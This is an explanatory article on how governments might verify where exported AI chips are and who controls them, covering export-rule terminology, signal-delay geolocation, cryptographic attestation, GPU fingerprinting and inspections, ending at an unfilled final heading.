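# Chip location verification and chip registries as evidence of who controls GPUs

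## Five meanings of controlling a GPU

Chip location verification and chip registries are two proposed ways for governments to track the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Location verification is any check, by signal, software or inspection, that a chip is at or near its declared site. A chip registry is a record of individual chips, their owners and their transfers between owners. Interest in both comes mostly from US export controls, which restrict who may receive the most powerful AI chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who possessed AI chips after export or what the holders did with them.

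Possessing a chip and deciding what it does are already two different things, and the word "control" can cover at least three more.

### Accelerators and the companies that handle them

An accelerator is a processor built to do thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Training or running an AI model requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. The most common kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The terms accelerator, GPU and AI chip are interchangeable below.

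US regulators rate these chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 GPU performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by eight gives 15,832, the TPP listed in National Law Review (2026).

Few H100 users bought the chip from Nvidia. Nvidia designs it, a foundry fabricates it, and another firm may package and test it. A processor needs memory, power, cooling and fast links to other processors to be useful, so manufacturers build the chips into servers, commonly eight to a server. Newer models also come in racks of 72. Some servers go straight to large customers, and others pass through distributors and resellers. Many end up with cloud companies, which rent computing to developers who may need thousands of accelerators for a few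 months but have neither the money nor the desire to own them for years. Export rules cover both the chips and the computers and electronic assemblies that contain them, according to Mondaq, a publisher of law-firm briefings.

### Why the rules ask about both place and user

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls, which mainly target China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes two stated aims: to limit Chinese access to advanced chips and to limit the AI applications that depend on them. It also describes concern about Chinese policies that put commercial technology to military use. Some of the controls apply to a technology, some to a country and some to named companies.

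If the rule covered only the destination country, a Chinese company could easily avoid it by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips and run them there. Since late 2023, BIS has therefore also required a licence when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS guidance in 2026 confirmed that the requirement applies to every destination outside the United States (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered*, 2026).

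Vetting only the buyer fails in a different way, because an approved buyer can pass the chips on. CNAS recounts one reported case involving 2,400 AI chips. A smuggler bought them from a reseller through a Malaysian shell company and put them in a data centre in Malaysia for inspectors to see. The inspectors were right about where the chips were at the time, but the smuggler later sent them to China.

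Another weakness of lists of named companies is that companies can reorganise. In November 2020 Huawei, a Chinese technology firm on the US blacklist known as the Entity List, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. Some of Huawei's research teams and design capabilities reportedly moved with it. BIS did not list Honor, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Honor could then resume licensing and partnerships with US firms.

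The law therefore restricts chips by location and by user, and it has recently widened the location restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, except to certain recipients that have US headquarters or a US parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November 2026. A licence requirement is not always a ban. Even for China and Macau, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

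### The Johor example

To distinguish the parties involved, suppose that a Singapore company owns 2,000 H100 GPUs and keeps them in a Malaysian operator's data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The owner leases the GPUs to a cloud reseller, which rents them to an AI developer whose parent company is in China.

The arrangement is plausible. The National Law Review article describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared able to rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. With eight chips per server, 2,000 H100s fill 250 servers and total about 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access (using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip).

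Who controls these GPUs? The answer depends on which of five relations the question is about.

The **site** is the physical place where a chip stands. Of the five relations, it is the one that measuring the chip can establish most directly. CNAS describes a scheme in which the chip returns a simple signal to servers in known regions, which lets officials calculate the greatest distance the chip can be from each server. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can also check the racks in person. Shipping papers are weaker evidence because they record where a carrier left a crate on one day. The site also determines whose police and courts can reach the hardware, so in Johor the Malaysian state has a kind of control that none of the companies has.

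The **custodian** is whoever physically holds the chip, usually the data-centre operator. A housing contract, server-hall entry logs and an inspection would all help to establish who that is. A custodian can cut the power or remove a server from the site, but may not know what the server is computing.

The **legal owner** is the person or company that holds title to the chip. To prove title, one would want the invoices and sale contracts from the manufacturer onwards, with serial numbers that identify the chip, and some assurance that the last recorded buyer has not resold it. Title can pass by signature alone, without changing the chip's location or operation, so no test of the hardware can detect such a sale.

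The legal owner usually has a **beneficial controller**, the person or parent organisation that ultimately owns or directs it. The evidence for this kind of control concerns companies, not chips: share registers, shareholder agreements, rights to appoint directors, and loans with conditions attached. The definition includes directing as well as owning because a minority shareholder with the right to appoint the board may direct a company that it does not own. Legal tests for beneficial control differ. Legal 500's *CBP Expands Requirements For Foreign Importers Of Record And For Customs Brokers* (2026) describes one for US importers that is based on substantial control or a stake of at least 25%.

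Last, the **operational user** is whoever decides what the chip computes, whether or not they own or hold it. Rental contracts, cloud account records, and logs of who signed in and which jobs they started would identify this party. The cloud company and its customers hold these records, which go out of date faster than records of the other kinds of control because a GPU may keep the same owner and site for years while its user changes daily.

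| Question | Answer in the Johor example | Nearest term in the export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? (site) | A data centre in Johor | Destination |
| Who physically holds it? (custodian) | The Malaysian operator | No exact term |
| Who has title to it? (legal owner) | The Singapore company | Purchaser, at the time of the export |
| Who ultimately owns or directs the owner? (beneficial controller) | X, the party behind the Singapore company | Ultimate parent |
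| Who decides what it computes? (operational user) | The developer with a parent in China | End-user, but only if it also receives the chip |

X is a placeholder because the contracts in the example need not name anyone behind the Singapore company. Replacing X with the Chinese parent would be a mistake, because that company is the parent of the developer, which owns no chips. Further evidence might show that one company is behind both the developer and the Singapore company, but the facts so far don't imply it.

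The table has no row for the cloud reseller, which leases the GPUs but neither owns nor physically possesses them. If it hands over whole machines, it doesn't choose what they compute either. But its customer file may be the only document outside the developer's own offices that connects the developer to these GPUs.

BIS has drawn some of the same distinctions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that in January 2025 BIS redesigned an approval scheme for data centres to allow for cases in which different parties own the building, provide its physical security, own the computing hardware, provide its "logical" security (roughly, control of accounts and software access) and can use the computing. BIS later withdrew the rule. The scheme divided custody more finely than the division above, since three different firms might own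 the building, guard it and control the passwords. It had no category for whoever controls the hardware's owner.

### Consignees, end users and parents

Export law developed around shipments, and much of its vocabulary names the parties to a shipment. For licence applications, BIS defines the purchaser as the person abroad who has entered into a transaction to buy the item. An intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a bank or freight forwarder, that takes possession of the goods to get them delivered. The ultimate consignee is the "principal party in interest" abroad who receives the goods, so someone who only forwards them does not count. The end-user is the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" them.

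An applicant names these parties before the chips are shipped. If the Singapore company sells its GPUs a year later, the old application will still list it as the purchaser, even though it no longer legally owns them. The listed parties also don't reliably show who has custody. The Malaysian operator receives the GPUs, but the Singapore company has the interest in the purchase and, on the more natural reading, is the ultimate consignee. The application might then include only the operator's address, or not mention the operator at all.

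The definition of the end-user is harder to apply because it requires the same party to receive and use the GPUs. The developer uses them but never receives them, and the Singapore company receives them but does not use them, unless leasing counts as use. Read literally, the definition may fit nobody in Johor. BIS now argues that its older rule on exports "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent was never limited to consignees and end users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads the phrase to also cover indirect purchasers and a remote user with more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of past deployments contestable. The dispute probably would not have arisen if "end-user" had clearly meant the operational user.

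Elsewhere BIS has treated consignee and user as separate parties. One condition in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, as printed in the Federal Register, is that the ultimate consignee screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. That condition would make little sense if the consignee always decided what the chips compute.

An exporter also depends on what its buyer is willing to disclose. The Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) considers a foreign buyer who resells goods and refuses, for competitive reasons, to tell the US seller who its customers are. The seller shows due diligence by asking but has no guarantee of an answer.

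"Headquarters" and "ultimate parent" describe a company rather than a shipment. "Ultimate parent" comes closest to the beneficial controller, and according to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule appears to require exporters to look at control as well as ownership. But the licence test depends only on a country. An exporter could answer the headquarters question by showing that the Singapore company's ultimate parent is headquartered in, say, Japan, without learning who directs that parent. The beneficial controller may also be a private individual, who has no headquarters.

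The test's result also depends on which company is tested, even when the chips, the building and the lease are the same. The result for the Singapore company depends on X, while the result for the developer is China.

Under the new reporting duty for the five added countries, suppliers who rely on the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients must send BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required contents as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Suppliers therefore report place, parentage and use separately, but the list does not include chip serial numbers, so BIS could learn from a report that 2,000 H100s went to Johor without learning which chips they were.

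### From a reply to a name

Location verification and chip registries would supply some of the missing facts. Suppose that a GPU in Johor replies to a location check, and that a registry lists the Singapore company as the owner of the GPU with that serial number. Somebody now concludes that X commands the chip. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. This chip answered the check.
2. It is at this site.
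3. The registered owner really owns it.
4. X controls that owner.
5. X decides what the chip computes.

Each premise needs its own evidence.

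## How signal delay limits where a chip can be

A computer in Singapore can establish that a GPU is nearby, without relying on the owner's word, by sending the GPU a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can't have come from far away. Engineers call this method delay-based geolocation. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia's tracking software infers a chip's location from network delay. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software.

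Brass and Aarne's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, works out how export-control officials might use the technique. A later implementation proposal that builds on the study has the same title.

### A timed challenge and its reply

The computer that does the timing is a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place. One round of the check has four steps:

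1. The landmark picks a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in its hardware.
3. The chip sends the signed number back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

The elapsed time is the round-trip time (RTT). The landmark must send a new random number in every round. If it reused an old one, the owner could save the chip's signed reply on an ordinary computer in Singapore and ship the chip to China.

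Under the implementation proposal, the custodian has to let the landmarks' messages through the data-centre firewall, which would normally block them as unsolicited. Most accelerators can't run a network protocol by themselves, so the server's CPU carries the messages. The designers must make sure that the CPU can only relay signatures, not produce them. In the proposal, each landmark typically takes 20 measurements in a row and keeps the fastest, because network congestion can only lengthen a round trip.

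It matters whether the landmark or the chip times the signal. In a different design, the chip measures its own distance from servers without verifying that they are genuine. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security company, explains that the operator of a private data centre could set up fake Google servers inside the building, and the chip would calculate that it was 5 milliseconds from a real one. Best's remedy is to authenticate the servers. If the landmark does the timing, the chip needs neither location data nor the current time.

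### The distance bound

Let d be the straight-line distance between the landmark and the chip, v the highest speed at which a signal can travel, and t the minimum time the chip needs to process the challenge and sign it. The challenge takes at least d/v to arrive. The chip then takes at least t, and the reply takes at least d/v to return. So

RTT ≥ 2d/v + t

and therefore

d ≤ v(RTT − t)/2.

Cables bend, routers hold packets in queues, and a busy server may be slow to respond. These all lengthen the round trip beyond the minimum, so the maximum distance calculated from it is larger but still correct.

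Subtracting the processing time t gives a smaller and more useful radius, but t must be no longer than the shortest processing time any owner could achieve. Suppose the verifier assumes that signing takes at least 1 ms, but a chip can do it in 0.2 ms. At the speed of light in fibre, the verifier's radius is then 80 km too small, and a chip just across a border might pass. Setting t to zero is always safe, and the calculations below do so, but every millisecond the chip spends signing then adds 100 km to the radius.

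The two reasonable choices for v are about 200 and 300 km per millisecond. The lower figure is the speed of light in glass fibre, which carries nearly all long-distance internet traffic. Radio waves and laser beams between satellites travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, so an owner who built such a link could in principle beat a limit based on fibre. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a verifier who wants a guarantee against any equipment the owner might buy should use the higher speed and accept a radius 50% larger.

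After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that using the vacuum limit to get that guarantee might wrongly reject chips that are close to a landmark more than half the time, because ordinary networks are too slow to meet it. They also doubted that many smugglers could exploit the gap between the two speeds, because a signal has to change from fibre to radio or laser when it leaves the data centre and back again at the other end, and each change takes time.

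### Why a slow reply proves little

Suppose one of the 2,000 H100s in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, answers a Singapore landmark in 2 ms. The chip must be within 200 km of the landmark if the signal travels at fibre speed, or within 300 km if it travels at vacuum speed. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 ms through perfectly straight fibre, or 13.3 ms over a perfect radio link, so at either speed the 2 ms reply rules out Hainan.

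Suppose the reply takes 25 ms. At fibre speed, that shows only that the chip is within 2,500 km. It could be in Hainan on an excellent cable, in Johor behind a slow router, or in Johor on a server whose owner has programmed it to wait 23 ms before answering.

A fast reply places the machine near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away or outside a forbidden country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which tested the method on rented GPUs, explains that whoever runs the machine can increase the round-trip time but cannot reduce it below the signal's true travel time.

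Slow replies are also common when everyone is honest. Brass and Aarne give the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A packet they traced from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart.

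The practical answer is to treat a chip as unverified if its reply takes longer than a set limit, whatever the reason for the delay. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes a CNAS proposal that sets this limit by dividing the round-trip distance between the chip and the export-control boundary by 300 km per millisecond. Measuring from the chip works if the landmark is close to the chip. Otherwise, the distance should be measured from the landmark to the boundary. For a landmark in Singapore and a boundary at Hainan, the limit is 13.3 ms, which is generous for a data centre in Johor.

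However, the 200 km circle around Singapore also contains all of Singapore and several Indonesian islands. The 2 ms reply rules out China by a wide margin but does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, let alone in a particular building. Brass and Aarne treat these as separate problems. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier, and they thought the technology was probably ready for it. Finding a chip that could be anywhere, when its owner doesn't want it found, is much harder.

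### What more landmarks add

Each landmark that gets a reply puts a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Suppose the Johor GPU also answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, in 3.2 ms. That is close to the physical minimum and puts the chip within 320 km of Kuala Lumpur at fibre speed. The Singapore circle alone allowed the chip to be up to 200 km beyond Singapore in the direction away from Kuala Lumpur. The second circle reduces that to 20 km, since anything farther would be more than 320 km from Kuala Lumpur. This rules out most of the Indonesian part of the Singapore circle.

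Even so, Johor and Singapore remain hard to tell apart. An extra 20 km adds 0.2 ms to the round trip, and a single busy router can add more than that.

Alpay and Alpay show that the size of the overlap depends on how close the nearest reliable landmark is. For one rented GPU, supposedly in Sofia, they measured round-trip times from 30 landmarks, and the shortest time gave a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. They then checked the overlap against Sofia and 11 decoy cities. Sofia passed and nine decoys failed, but Reykjavik also passed. For an Nvidia B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. The nearest probe answered in 0.79 ms, which gave a radius of 79 km. The result placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and all 11 decoys failed. An older V100, measured with 167 probes, could only be placed within 270 km of its declared site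 because its nearest reliable probe was farther away.

These results are encouraging, though the tests were gentle. The hosts gave no sign of trying to deceive anyone, and it doesn't take much to distinguish a European data centre from Sydney or Buenos Aires. In the B200 test the probes timed replies from an open network port on the host machine, not a signature made by the GPU. (The paper relies on a separate fingerprint of the GPU to connect the two.)

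One of the 169 probes reported a reply in under a millisecond, although its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible. Alpay and Alpay concluded that the registration was wrong and dropped the probe. A landmark that is registered in the wrong place or has been hacked can make a chip look nearer to a location than it is, which the chip's owner can't do. Brass and Aarne cite a 2021 experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues designed the system in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) to keep working when some of its landmarks report false information.

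### Physical limits and fitted curves

Long before anyone wanted to locate AI chips, researchers were using signal delay to locate internet hosts, often to check that a cloud company was storing data where it had promised. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) call the general method active geolocation. They note that it can be very slow when there are many machines to find and the landmarks are far from them, so they look for ways to use fewer landmarks.

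Many of these systems base their limit on how far a signal usually gets in a given time in ordinary traffic, rather than on the speed of light. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a paper on locating cloud servers, describes an early example called Constraint-Based Data Geolocation. Its landmarks, whose positions were known, first pinged one another so that the researchers could fit a straight line relating delay to distance. The landmarks then pinged the target server, and the researchers used the line to work out the areas where it might be. The implementation proposal takes a similar approach from Sheng and colleagues, drawing a curve that about 95% of the measured pairs fall under and treating it as the maximum distance for each delay.

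The fitted curve gives much smaller circles, which are probably more informative when the owner is honest. But about one measured pair in 20 lies beyond the curve, so its "maximum" is weaker than the one in the formula above. A determined owner can also arrange to be one of those exceptions by leasing dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that would carry the owner's traffic without the congestion and detours of the public internet. A chip on such a line responds faster than it would over a normal connection of the same distance, so a fitted curve will place it too close. Brass and Aarne put the price of a single strand at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is small compared with the value of 2,000 H100s.

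An owner can't get around the 200 km limit by using dark fibre, because the signal still travels through glass. A verifier can use either a loose bound that holds against nearly any owner or a tight estimate that assumes an ordinary network connection.

Added delay also undermines a best estimate more than an upper bound. If a system treats a slow reply as a sign of distance, the owner can shift its estimate by slowing the reply. Brass and Aarne report that Gill and colleagues used this method in 2010 to shift apparent locations by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. If the verifier uses only upper bounds, the delay just enlarges the region where the chip could be. That region may become suspiciously large, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes, and in an extreme case could span the globe.

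### The Tokyo and Shanghai test

The case study in Brass and Aarne uses real ping data to compare two hypothetical chips. A Japanese company buys both, installs one in central Tokyo, and resells the other to a restricted Chinese company, which runs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka.

The average one-way time from Tokyo to Osaka was 4.665 ms. At 200 km per millisecond, that gives a radius of 933 km, and Brass and Aarne conclude that the first chip could not plausibly be in China. North Korea is inside the circle, but they consider it very unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 ms. The one-way time from Shanghai was 24.24 ms, which gives a radius of 4,848 km. China and much of East and Southeast Asia are well inside that circle, so the second chip fails the test. Officials would have a reason to investigate its owner, but the result would not prove where the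 chip is or that the owner did anything wrong.

The example rules out China for the Tokyo chip by assuming that signals travel at fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is only about 1,350 km from Osaka. A verifier who wanted a guarantee based on physical limits would therefore have to treat a chip that really is in Tokyo as possibly in China. Using the fastest reply instead of the average would help, and a landmark in Tokyo, which the example deliberately leaves out, would help far more. If the chip replied to that landmark in 2 ms, it could be no more than 300 km away, even at the vacuum speed.

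### Sites near a restricted border

The table gives the shortest physically possible round-trip time for four distances between a landmark and a restricted location. A reply has to arrive in less than this time to show that the chip isn't at the restricted location, so the closer the landmark is to that location, the faster the reply has to be.

| Landmark | Restricted place | Approximate distance | Minimum in fibre | Minimum in a vacuum |
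|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13.3 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,350 km | 13.5 ms | 9 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Brass and Aarne give the Polish port of Gdansk as a difficult case because it is close to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. To show that it isn't in the city of Kaliningrad, a chip licensed for Gdansk would have to answer a landmark in Gdansk in under a millisecond, including the time to sign the challenge. The fastest B200 reply that Alpay and Alpay recorded, 0.79 ms, would just be good enough, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. At vacuum speed, the same reply gives a radius of nearly 120 km, which includes the city of Kaliningrad. Other Russian territory is closer to Gdansk, so the reply would actually have to be even faster.

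If officials relax the limit so that honest operators in Gdansk can pass, a chip in Kaliningrad may pass as well. Its owner could lease a dark-fibre strand to Gdansk, which Brass and Aarne roughly estimate would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The chip's connection would only need to be about as fast as a mediocre one within Gdansk.

Officials can put more landmarks around the sites in question. The implementation proposal recommends dense coverage near the borders between the two Koreas and between Taiwan and China. But an adversary can more easily tamper with landmarks close to it, and a compromised landmark is worse than none. For the most difficult sites, the proposal suggests adding a satellite receiver.

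### Accuracy figures and costs

Brass and Aarne give the precision of delay-based methods as about 10 km to about 1,000 km. The range is wide partly because researchers used very different landmark networks and partly because "accuracy" can mean several things.

The most optimistic figure is a median error of less than 10 km, which Ma and colleagues achieved in 2023 with excellent landmark coverage. The implementation proposal has a more cautious target of about 100 km. It cites work in Europe by Kohls and Diaz, who used 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes, and work in the United States by Sheng and colleagues, who used 450 landmarks. A median error of 100 km means that half the estimates were off by more than that. *BFT-PoLoc* claims location within 100 km "for a large fraction of the area", which is much more useful in the middle of a big country than near a border. None of these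 figures is a guaranteed maximum distance like the one the formula gives.

Smaller figures circulate in the political debate over the method. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the US bill, says about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best and attributes the figure to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. But Voltgrid News took the figure from Tech Times, which cited CSET, and mentions no experiment or landmark network behind it. To get a 32 km bound from signal speed in fibre, the complete round trip, including signing, would have to take about a third of a millisecond. That might be possible in a city well covered by landmarks, but the figure is too thinly sourced to rely on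 as a general description of the method. The accompanying claim that the method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres is plausible at any of these accuracies.

The cost also depends on the number of landmarks. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen servers would cover the world if the only aim were to keep chips out of restricted countries. Their estimate, which they called "extremely tentative", was $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it, with a total of less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later, much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The implementation proposal has no budget, but it includes renting servers from cloud companies to save money. Both estimates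 are small for a government programme. The European and American research used 80 and 450 landmarks, which suggests that the higher estimate is closer to what 100 km accuracy would require across several continents.

Transformer reports that the method was successfully demonstrated on Nvidia H100s, with landmark servers running on Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service. The Center for AI Safety also mentions working H100 prototypes. Neither source gives the team that ran the demonstration, the number of chips or the size of the error. The demonstration is some evidence that an H100 can answer a timed challenge from rented servers, and it makes the cost estimates a little more believable. It doesn't support an accuracy figure or show how well the method would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

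### Satellites, addresses and inspectors

A satellite receiver could in theory locate a chip far more precisely than signal delay can, since GPS is accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions. But GPS signals are weak and often don't get through the walls of a data centre. A larger problem is that the receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust whatever signals reached it. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and another in which a University of Texas team steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. Military GPS is encrypted but not available for this purpose. Galileo, the European system, offers signals that a receiver can authenticate. Under the implementation proposal, data centres near borders would use these signals, and the operator would have to install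 an antenna.

Looking up a chip's IP address costs almost nothing, and commercial databases match these addresses to places. However, a virtual private network (VPN) or other relay can make traffic from one country appear under an address in another. The lookup will catch an owner who is careless about hiding the chip's location, and it can support other evidence. Alpay and Alpay used it for the GPU that their timings placed in either Sofia or Reykjavik. Its address belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company, which was enough to settle on Sofia because the host had no reason to lie.

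Only a visit can show which building and rack a chip is in. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an inspection in which officials obtain the inventory and rack map beforehand, then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against BIS records. They rate both this and the delay-based check as highly effective, but the inspection is intrusive and labour-intensive, and BIS has few people to send. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that in-person inspections "don't really happen". A live video tour is cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it lower because an operator could stage the tour or generate the video with AI.

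Inspectors can also be fooled in person. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men with ties to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the schemers filled racks with non-working replicas of servers that had already left, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the machines actually run.

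The replica servers, made of cardboard and stickers, couldn't have signed a random number, so a timed challenge would probably have exposed them sooner than an in-person inspector. But a challenge can't reach a chip in a crate or a warehouse, where it has no power or network connection. Avellar and Grunewald would run delay checks continuously, use video for occasional confirmation, and send inspectors when a reading looked wrong or the shipment was especially risky.

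## Identifying the chip that answers, and interpreting silence

A timed reply limits how far away the signing key can be, which limits the chip's distance only if the key is still inside the chip. Suppose someone extracts the key from one of the H100s in Johor, puts it in an ordinary server in the same rack, and ships the GPU to Hainan. The server can still answer the Singapore landmark in 2 ms with a valid signature. If the key had never left the GPU, the server would have to forward the challenge to Hainan and wait for the signature, and the reply would arrive at least 13 ms too late.

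### How attestation ties a key to a chip

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by which a chip proves its identity. Each chip signs with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. The manufacturer signs a certificate for that public key with its own master key, usually called the root of trust. A verifier who trusts the master key can check the certificate, then use it to check the chip's reply.

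The chip can also sign measurements of the firmware it is running. In Nvidia's system, software on the server collects these measurements from the GPU and sends the signed result to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A fail can mean just that the firmware is out of date.

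All of this shows that the reply came from something that holds the chip's key. Whether it came from the chip itself depends on how hard the key is to extract. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites Nvidia's documentation to argue that the company did not design its key storage to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. The keys belong to a feature called Confidential Computing, which mainly protects a cloud customer's data while the processor works on it. Protecting the keys is harder in export control, because the custodian has the chip for years and may be the attacker.

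Once a chip's key is stolen, the identity and location checks both fail, and the verifier sees nothing wrong. Whoever has the key can also sign a false statement that the firmware is intact. If every chip has a different key, each theft compromises only one chip, so a smuggler with 2,000 GPUs would have to steal 2,000 keys. A thief with the manufacturer's master key could do far more damage by certifying chips that don't exist. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. One clear sign of theft would be the same chip identity replying quickly to landmarks in two distant countries within the same minute.

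### Recognising a GPU by its irregularities

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy to another machine than a cryptographic key. These differences exist even between GPUs of the same model, and they affect the order in which a GPU's parts finish a task.

A GPU contains many processing units that run in parallel. In Tee and Happel's test, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) in each unit tries to add one to a shared counter. The units race to do this, and each records the number it found there, which gives its place in the order. After many rounds, the recorded numbers form the fingerprint. The verifier supplies a random number, the seed, which determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits before joining the race. A new seed produces a different fingerprint, so the seed serves the same purpose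 as the random number in a signed challenge.

The manufacturer or a verifier would have to run the test on each chip before sale and store the results. Later, a trusted server would send one of the stored seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprints. Tee and Happel refined an earlier method by Hohentanner and colleagues largely through trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish the inner workings of its GPUs. They can show that the order differs from chip to chip, but not exactly which circuit features cause it.

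The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. Eight of each ten runs served as the stored record and the other two as later checks. They identified each GPU by finding the stored fingerprint with the smallest total difference from the new one. This method was right 98.8% of the time with a single run and 100% of the time with the better match from two runs, where the 95% confidence interval had a lower bound of 98.5%.

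That is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 GPUs is a very small fleet. Even if accuracy stayed at 98.8%, a single round on the 2,000 GPUs in Johor would misidentify about 24 of them. Accuracy would probably fall with so many more fingerprints to confuse, and Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more runs per chip. The experiment was also easier than real verification because every GPU was in the records, so it was enough to pick the nearest match. An inspector would need a cut-off that rejects an unregistered substitute. The experiment also did not establish whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport, restarts or a change of temperature.

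The running time looks like a more serious obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while the distance calculation depends on milliseconds. If an owner found a way to run the test 1% faster, the 29 ms saved would be enough for a signal to travel through fibre to a chip 2,900 km away, farther than Hainan, and back. To keep the error below 100 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03% of the run. Tee and Happel recognise the problem and mention overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way an owner might gain time. Using a quick signature for the timing and a slow fingerprint for the identity wouldn't solve it. The owner could use a stolen key in Johor to answer the first challenge and the real GPU in Hainan to answer the second, with a delay too small to notice.

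Registration would also take time. Daily checks over five years would use 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, every GPU would have to run the test for nearly 12 hours before sale. Tee and Happel also leave open whether an owner could simulate the chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip. They suggest developing many different tests, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones would still risk failing a new one. Fingerprinting is a promising supplement to keys, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace them.

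### What Fleet Intelligence collects

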